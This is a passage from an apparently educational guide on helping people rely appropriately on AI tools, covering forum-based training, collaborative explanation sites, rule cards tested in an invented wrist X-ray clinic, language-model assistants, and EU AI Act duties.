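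*The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (Mamun and Mueller, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether information from these forums helps other people. Participants who received it were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous conditions in simulated driving. This task is closer to a real decision than a quiz about a tool classifier, since a driver who anticipates a hazard has time to take over. But the researchers provided the information, so the experiments don't show that drivers would find it on a forum by themselves.

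Related simulation studies that used forum observations as training material had more mixed results. Participants detected more abnormal driving after the training, but they trusted and relied on the car less overall. It is unclear whether they relied on it less only in situations where it tends to fail.

### Seeing what colleagues did with the advice

Forums require users to stop work and search. Social transparency, which Upol Ehsan and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead puts other people's experience next to the AI system's output. As Ehsan and Riedl explain, it annotates the output with "the 4W": who did what, when and why.

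Their example is a salesperson whose bid fails even though the AI model behind it is accurate and comes with a technical explanation. Such an explanation covers only the model, but a sale also depends on the people and organisations involved. The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI* describes a system for managing firewalls that was also accurate and gave technical explanations of its decisions, but almost nobody used it. The director of the team responsible thought it needed better models and better-written explanations.

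In an invented example of social transparency, the clerk might read in a note next to a 6 that a colleague changed a digit like this to a 0 on Tuesday because no postcode in that town begins with a 6. The classifier could not have given this reason, because it reads one digit at a time and has no information about postcodes. The method also works with a completely opaque system, since the notes describe what people did and not how the model works.

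Ehsan and Riedl argue that this context helps people make better decisions. Their sales scenario illustrates the argument but can't establish how often the notes would lead someone to override the right outputs. The notes could also do harm. If five colleagues have accepted a wrong 6 without looking at the form, seeing their names may persuade a sixth to do the same. The note should therefore include whether the decision was correct, if anyone knows.

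### How shared explanations go wrong

Most remedies for a site's failures are still proposals. Checking entries against the system's results, as Mamun's raters did, has the most direct evidence behind it.

The simplest way collaborative explanation can fail is that a user confidently gives a wrong answer. Mamun anticipates the objection that human explanations won't help if they are wrong, and replies that people can learn from errors they recognise. But these errors are hard for a reader to recognise. The colleague who blamed thick pens had seen a few misread zeros written in thick pen, and a newcomer could not have told from the comment that it was mistaken. Discussion may not settle the matter either. The thesis cites a study of an online diabetes forum where members tended to express a range of opinions instead of confirming a consensus.

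If contributors attached the digits they are talking about, readers could test their claims. A supervisor could also have two people check each popular entry against a sample of forms. Mamun's test with statements about another classifier suggests that this can work, because the raters accepted only one of the 18 as correct. But those raters could look up the right answers and were assigned to find mistakes. Nobody has tested whether ordinary readers of a CXAI site would notice as many.

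Votes are supposed to bring good answers to the top. According to research that Mamun reviews, the number of votes for or against an answer indicates its quality. But another study in the same review found that people on an academic question-and-answer site rated answers higher if they were longer, came sooner or came from someone with authority. None of these makes a claim about a classifier true, so a supervisor's early, detailed theory about thick pens could easily stay above a new clerk's one-line comment about tails, even if the clerk is right.

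One remedy would be to ask readers whether the entry held for the next digit they tried it on, instead of asking for general approval. The site could then display "held 31 times, failed 9 times" in place of a score. These reports could still be biased, because people who like an entry may be more likely to report its successes than its failures. Mamun's experiments tested neither votes nor any alternative to them.

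Complaints also give a distorted picture of how often a system fails. The number of posts about an error depends on two things:

expected posts = number of times the error happens × chance that someone reports it

Suppose the classifier misreads 1,000 zeros with tails in a month, and clerks are so used to this that they report only one in 500, so the site gets two posts. In the same month it reads ten coffee stains as eights, which people find funny, and they report half of them. The stain error is a hundred times rarer but gets five posts, so a clerk who relies on the site will watch for stains.

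Linja and colleagues expect distortions of this kind in the Tesla posts. Drivers may over-report strange failures and under-report minor ones, and may keep quiet about serious accidents while pursuing a legal or insurance claim. Activists, competitors or investors might also invent problems. Linja and colleagues think few posts were false, because other drivers discussed and confirmed many of the reported problems, especially the common ones. Confirmation is good evidence that a problem exists but much weaker evidence of how common it is, since drivers who have never had the problem may see no reason to reply.

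People may rely on a system too little if they read only complaints about it on social media, or too much if they read only success stories. Hope (2024), in *Tesla Scrutinized for Misleading Robotaxi, Full Self-Driving Claims*, reports that the US road-safety regulator objected to posts from Tesla itself because it was concerned that they gave the impression that the cars could drive fully autonomously. One post claimed that a Tesla had driven a man 13 miles to hospital while he was having a heart attack. For the digit classifier, the remedy is to count cases, as the third clerk did.

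A small office may instead have too few posts. The thesis mentions Tapestry, an early system for filtering documents. Its designers distinguished eager users, who wrote notes on documents, from casual users, who waited for the notes. A team of five clerks might not include any eager users. With so few people, mistaken entries will also probably go uncorrected.

Mamun recommends points, reputation and bounties, and cites research suggesting that points increase participation on other question-and-answer sites. But points for posting could encourage clerks to post every hunch. The CXAI entries came from participants in a study, so they don't show whether employees would contribute during a working day, with or without rewards. Making it easier to contribute might increase participation more than rewards would. A button next to each reading could send the scanned digit to the site, so the clerk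 would only have to add a sentence.

An entry may also become outdated when the software changes. If the developers retrain the classifier on more zeros with tails, the warning about tails becomes false. It will still have its votes and its place at the top of the search results, so clerks may go on checking sixes unnecessarily. Missing a new error is worse, because a clerk who finds twenty entries about the old version and none about sevens may conclude that the classifier reads sevens reliably. Linja and colleagues list the age of reports among the limitations of social media for systems that keep changing.

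Recording the software version would at least let readers see that an entry is old. The attached scans allow a better check. After each update, someone could run the illustration's 40 digits through the new classifier and mark the entry as outdated if the classifier now reads the 12 zeros correctly. This would take a few minutes, but it would detect only changes in errors that clerks had already reported.

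## Choosing, combining and updating the methods

The clerk's supervisor could write a rule card this month but couldn't improve the digit classifier's explanations, because only its developers can change the software. The choice of method therefore depends partly on what a team controls. It also depends on whether anyone is using the system yet.

| | Explanation Scorecard | Cognitive tutorial | CXAI site |
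|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | At least two raters, usually developers | A writer, with help from experienced users | Users, plus someone to check and update entries |
| When it can start | During design, before the system has users | Once there are outputs to compare with the right answers | Once people are using the system |
| What the team must know about the system | What explanations the software produces | Its regular errors and how often they happen, but not its code | Nothing at first |
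| What it gives users | Nothing directly | Rules, examples and practice | Colleagues' observations and a place to ask questions |
| Cost | The raters' time, plus any changes to the software | Under six weeks to prepare Linja's driving tutorial, and 45 minutes per learner | The time of contributors and checkers, which nobody has measured |
| Strongest outcome so far | No measured benefit to users | In Linja's third study, 92% correct predictions, against 73% without training | In Mamun's first experiment, 65% of questions right, against 54% with the raw results |

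The outcomes in the last row come from different tasks, so they can't be used to tell which method works best, and none of them measures reliance. The closest result on actual decisions is the gain in accuracy on the traffic-light task after Mozannar and colleagues' onboarding lessons.

The Scorecard is most useful to a team that is still designing a system or choosing between products. A tutorial suits a system with a few common errors that follow a pattern, while a site suits one with many users who run into different problems. The methods also work together. Linja took the rules for the driving tutorial from drivers' posts, and a team can post a rule card on the site for users to correct.

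### What developers, managers and end users ask for

The Stakeholder Playbook, a list of what people in different jobs want to know about an AI system, can help a team decide who needs what. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, drew it up after interviewing 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. The Playbook covers nine groups, including lawyers, trainers and policy makers. Three of them matter most here:

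| Role | What they want to know | What they want access to |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How much more data would be worth collecting | Realistic cases from the workplace, and a way to change inputs and see the result |
| Program managers and team leaders | How the system works in general, what data it takes in, where its limits are and how it will fit with other systems | Trusted engineers, experienced practitioners, and vendors who do not "dumb things down" |
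| End users | How the system works in general and in particular cases, whether it is worth using, and what to do when it goes wrong | Its developers, and the chance to explore it for themselves |

The clerk's manager might ask whether the classifier was trained on forms like the office's, while the clerk would still want to know which sixes to check.

Only three of the 18 participants said explicitly that they wanted explanations of how AI systems work, and several said they did not care or did not need to know. Yet 11 said that they or others sometimes needed to examine the technical details. Participants asked about a system's data more often than about its inner workings. Many went to engineers and other users when the explanations they received were too shallow or too technical, and one learned more from YouTube than from anyone. This supports giving people a site where they can ask questions,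 even if they already have a tutorial.

The interviews are weaker evidence about ordinary end users. All the participants had postgraduate degrees, and the four who described themselves as end users had other main jobs at the time. Participants talked about other people's need for explanations more often than their own. A team should therefore treat the Playbook as a list of questions to ask its own staff.

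*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) offers a simpler scheme. It describes developers as knowing a lot about the technology but little about the field where it is used, and "operators" such as doctors as the reverse. Its other groups are auditors and the patients or customers affected by a decision. The scheme is a useful reminder to consider patients, whom the Playbook leaves out, but people fit these categories less neatly than it suggests. All but two of the Playbook's participants had experience in more than one role, and some users understood enough computer science to want the technical details.

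### A clinic introduces an image-reading tool

Suppose a walk-in clinic buys a tool that reads X-rays of injured wrists. The tool labels each image "fracture" or "no fracture", and the clinician on duty decides what to do. A hospital radiologist reports on every image the next day. (The clinic and its figures are invented.)

Two staff members first rate the tool's explanations separately. The tool marks the suspected fracture with a heat map and shows a few examples it read correctly, so both raters give it Level 2 on the Scorecard. They also note that it shows no failures. The clinic can't change the software, but it can collect examples of failures itself.

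The staff run the tool on 1,000 old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, find two patterns in its false alarms, and confirm both on a second batch. In children, the tool often mistakes a growth plate, the band of cartilage near the end of a growing bone, for a fracture. Of its 90 flags at growth plates, 54 were false. It also mistakes old, healed fractures for new ones, and 28 of its 35 flags at healed fractures were false. The missed fractures have nothing obvious in common, so the staff can't write a rule about them. Instead, they tell clinicians how many fractures the tool missed and ask them to keep reading every "no fracture" image themselves.

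The card for healed fractures tells clinicians to compare the image with the patient's earlier X-rays. The card for growth plates says that a flag there is usually a false alarm.

Some clinicians may object to rules of any kind. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians reviewed possible explanations for an intensive-care tool and unanimously rejected one that summarised the model as a set of rules. They worried that less expert staff would learn incorrect or clinically unvalidated rules, and two warned of "false security". The clinic's cards describe the tool's errors, not how to treat patients, but a hurried reader could easily take "usually a false alarm" as medical advice.

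Other clinicians see more need for explanation and training. A senior nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked cardiovascular staff about three kinds of machine-generated explanation. It found that none of the three met every clinical need and concluded that training users was crucial. These are opinions about what would help, so the clinic still has to test its cards.

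Meanwhile, the team opens a site where staff can report surprising outputs. Contributors remove anything that identifies the patient and record the software version and the X-ray machine. Unlike the clerk, they can check the next day whether the tool was right, using the radiologist's report. If an error may have harmed someone, they also report it through the clinic's usual safety procedure. The site includes a link for contacting the vendor's engineers, since Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving users a quick way to reach a system's developers when something odd happens.

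In the second week, a radiographer posts two images in which the tool has flagged the edge of a plastic hand rest. A colleague goes through that month's flags and finds six more, all from the newer of the clinic's two X-ray machines. The old X-rays could not have shown this error because they predate the new machine.

To measure reliance, half the clinicians study the two cards and the other half do not. Both halves then read the same 100 recent X-rays with the tool's help. The tool is right on 85 of them. The table gives the average clinician's decisions, rounded to whole images:

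| | Without cards | With cards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "fracture" labels followed | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Correct "no fracture" labels followed | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| False alarms followed | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Missed fractures accepted as healthy | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Correct decisions | 87 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Patients sent home with a fracture | 5 | 7 |

The cards worked by most measures. Clinicians followed 6 of the tool's 15 wrong outputs instead of 11, and joint accuracy rose by three points. But they also sent home two more patients with fractures. This could be chance, so the team looks at the fractures clinicians dismissed and finds that most were at children's growth plates. In the old X-rays, 36 of the 90 growth-plate flags were real fractures, but the card had given clinicians a reason to ignore such flags.

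The mistake was to treat a false alarm and a missed fracture as equally bad. If p is the chance that a flag is false, dismissing it without further checks makes sense only when

p × harm of treating a healthy wrist > (1 − p) × harm of missing a fracture

For growth plates, p is 0.6, so dismissing the flag is justified only if a missed fracture does less than 1.5 times as much harm as unnecessary treatment. The clinic's doctors think it does far more harm than that. The revised card keeps the count, but its advice is now to ask a colleague or treat the wrist as broken until the radiologist reports. It also shows real growth-plate fractures next to false alarms. The team adds a card about the hand rest, then repeats the test with new X-rays because the clinicians have already seen the old ones.

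### Explanations along the patient's path through care

The wrist tool also affects people who never see its screen. *Beyond Algorithms*, the 2026 healthcare proposal by Mamun and colleagues, uses two frameworks for analysing healthcare, Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) 2.0 and 3.0, to identify where cognitive tutorials and CXAI should appear as a patient moves through care. The aim is to make explanation part of the care system as well as the software.

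In the wrist clinic, this might mean a tutorial for clinicians before they start using the tool, a shared site for staff while they use it, and a short page for a parent whose child goes home after a disputed flag. The page could explain what the tool looked for, who checked the image and which symptoms mean the child should come back. Mamun and colleagues report that caregivers often struggle when an AI system's output is unclear or incomplete. They also cite qualitative research in which patients preferred to get explanations through conversation, so a nurse should probably go through the page with the parent.

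The proposal does not test whether the methods help. A test would need different measures for patients and caregivers, because they usually can't accept or override an output. Researchers could check whether the parent understood that the tool might have missed a fracture, and whether the parent came back when the symptoms called for it.

### When the system changes

Hoffman and colleagues argue that explaining is always an ongoing task, because users need new explanations when the system, its data or the work around it changes. They do not say how to identify explanations that have become false, but a team can rerun the cases its rules are based on, as the clerks could with their 40 digits.

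After an update to the wrist tool, the clinic can run the new version on the same 1,000 X-rays and list every output that has changed. Suppose it finds 25 corrections and 15 new errors. The tool is now more accurate overall, but clinicians have not been trained to expect the new errors. If those errors share a pattern, the clinic needs a new card. The clinic should also add recent X-rays to the collection and withhold some of them from the vendor, which might otherwise train the next version on the test cases.

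Every rule with a count needs rechecking after an update, because retraining can change the tool's behavior on images the developers never meant to affect. Rules that tell clinicians they can relax should be rechecked first, because if one no longer holds, clinicians may not look where the tool now fails. Rules about errors that could seriously harm a patient come next. Limits set by the tool's input are more likely to last. If the tool receives only the X-ray, no retraining will enable it to take account of where the patient feels pain.

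A rule can also expire without any change to the software. Let q be the share of patients with a fracture, S the share of fractures that the tool flags, and F the share of healthy wrists that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are false = (1 − q) × F ÷ [(1 − q) × F + q × S]

If the tool flags 90% of fractures and 10% of healthy wrists, and 30% of patients have a fracture, about 21% of its flags are false. If the clinic starts to X-ray many more minor injuries and only 5% of patients have a fracture, the figure rises to 68%. The tool hasn't changed, but any card that gives the old figure is now wrong. For the same reason, one clinic shouldn't copy another's figures without checking them against its own patients.

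To notice such changes between updates, the clinic can keep a running count for each card. According to the growth-plate card, 60% of flags are false. If only 5 of the next 20 are false, the rule is probably out of date, because a result that low would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. A team that looks at many cards every week will see some unusual runs by chance, so it should count more cases before withdrawing a card.

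The count works only if someone finds out the right answer. If clinicians dismissed growth-plate flags and nobody checked those images again, nobody would notice if the card became wrong. At the clinic, the radiologist's reports provide the right answers. The clerk's office has no equivalent, so someone there would have to check a random sample of the digits that the rules treat as safe. Even if 60 sampled digits contained no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 5%.

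Withdrawing a card doesn't make people forget it. Clinicians who learned that the tool confuses growth plates with fractures may keep doubting those flags after an update has fixed the problem. They would need to see cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, and practise on similar ones.

### Language-model assistants

A digit classifier like Linja's gives the same answer each time it receives the same scan. A language-model assistant may answer differently when someone rewords a request, or even repeats it exactly, which makes it harder to write rules that describe its errors.

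Suppose the clinic uses an assistant to turn radiologists' reports into letters for patients, and one letter in five leaves out the follow-up date. If the assistant always omits the date from certain reports, such as those that give it in a table, a rule card would help staff learn which letters to check. But if it omits the date at random, staff would have to check every letter, because no tutorial could teach them to predict which ones were wrong.

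To find out, the team could generate ten letters from each of 50 reports. If ten of the reports account for all the omissions, the team should look for what those reports have in common. If nearly every report produces one or two faulty letters, there is probably no useful rule. The team should also not treat the 500 letters as 500 independent cases. If the assistant always fails on ten of the 50 reports, a 95% confidence interval for the share of reports affected is about 11% to 33%. Counting 100 faulty letters out of 500 would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 17% to 24%.

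The team also needs to test the requests that staff actually type. Giving everyone the same template would remove one source of variation and make any rule more reliable. The supplier may still change the model behind the assistant, so the team should keep the 50 reports and repeat the test after each change, or at regular intervals if the supplier doesn't announce changes.

Conversation also introduces the problem of sycophancy, which the lesson on writing prompts in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) only partly solved. A tutorial for a language-model assistant may therefore also need to teach users rules for their own behavior, such as asking for the assistant's view before giving their own.

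The Explanation Scorecard is less informative for these assistants because a chatbot can make up a reason, a diagnosis of its failures or a counterfactual on request. Explanation cards are also hard to apply to them. The loan card by Günther and colleagues lets the provider state how far an applicant's savings can change before the explanation no longer holds, but the wording of a request has no comparable scale.

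A CXAI site may adapt best, as long as posts include the full request, the model version and a count such as "wrong in 7 of 10 attempts".

None of the experiments on rule cards or CXAI sites used a language model. The closest evidence comes from Mozannar and colleagues' onboarding lessons for GPT-3.5, which did not improve people's answers to exam questions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends reports on model behavior that would resemble a set of rule cards, but they are only a proposal. For now, testing repeated outputs is a sensible way to adapt the methods to language models, but nobody has shown that it helps people rely on assistants appropriately.

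### Legal duties in the European Union

A clinic in the European Union also has duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed some of the Act's text and dates.

The AI literacy duty already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers (organisations that supply AI systems or use them in their work) must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the staff who operate the systems. They must consider the staff's knowledge and training, the setting, and the people the system will be used on. The original article required them to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy, but the new one does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

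The duties on instructions and oversight apply to high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to supply clear instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it risky. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the competence and training requirements in Article 26(2) remain despite the softer wording on AI literacy.

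The Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited.

If the wrist tool is a high-risk medical device and reached the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The clinic would therefore need to ask the vendor how each major update affects the tool's legal status and the rule cards. The cards and the site may help staff oversee the tool, but they don't replace the provider's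 instructions or show that the clinic has met its legal duties.
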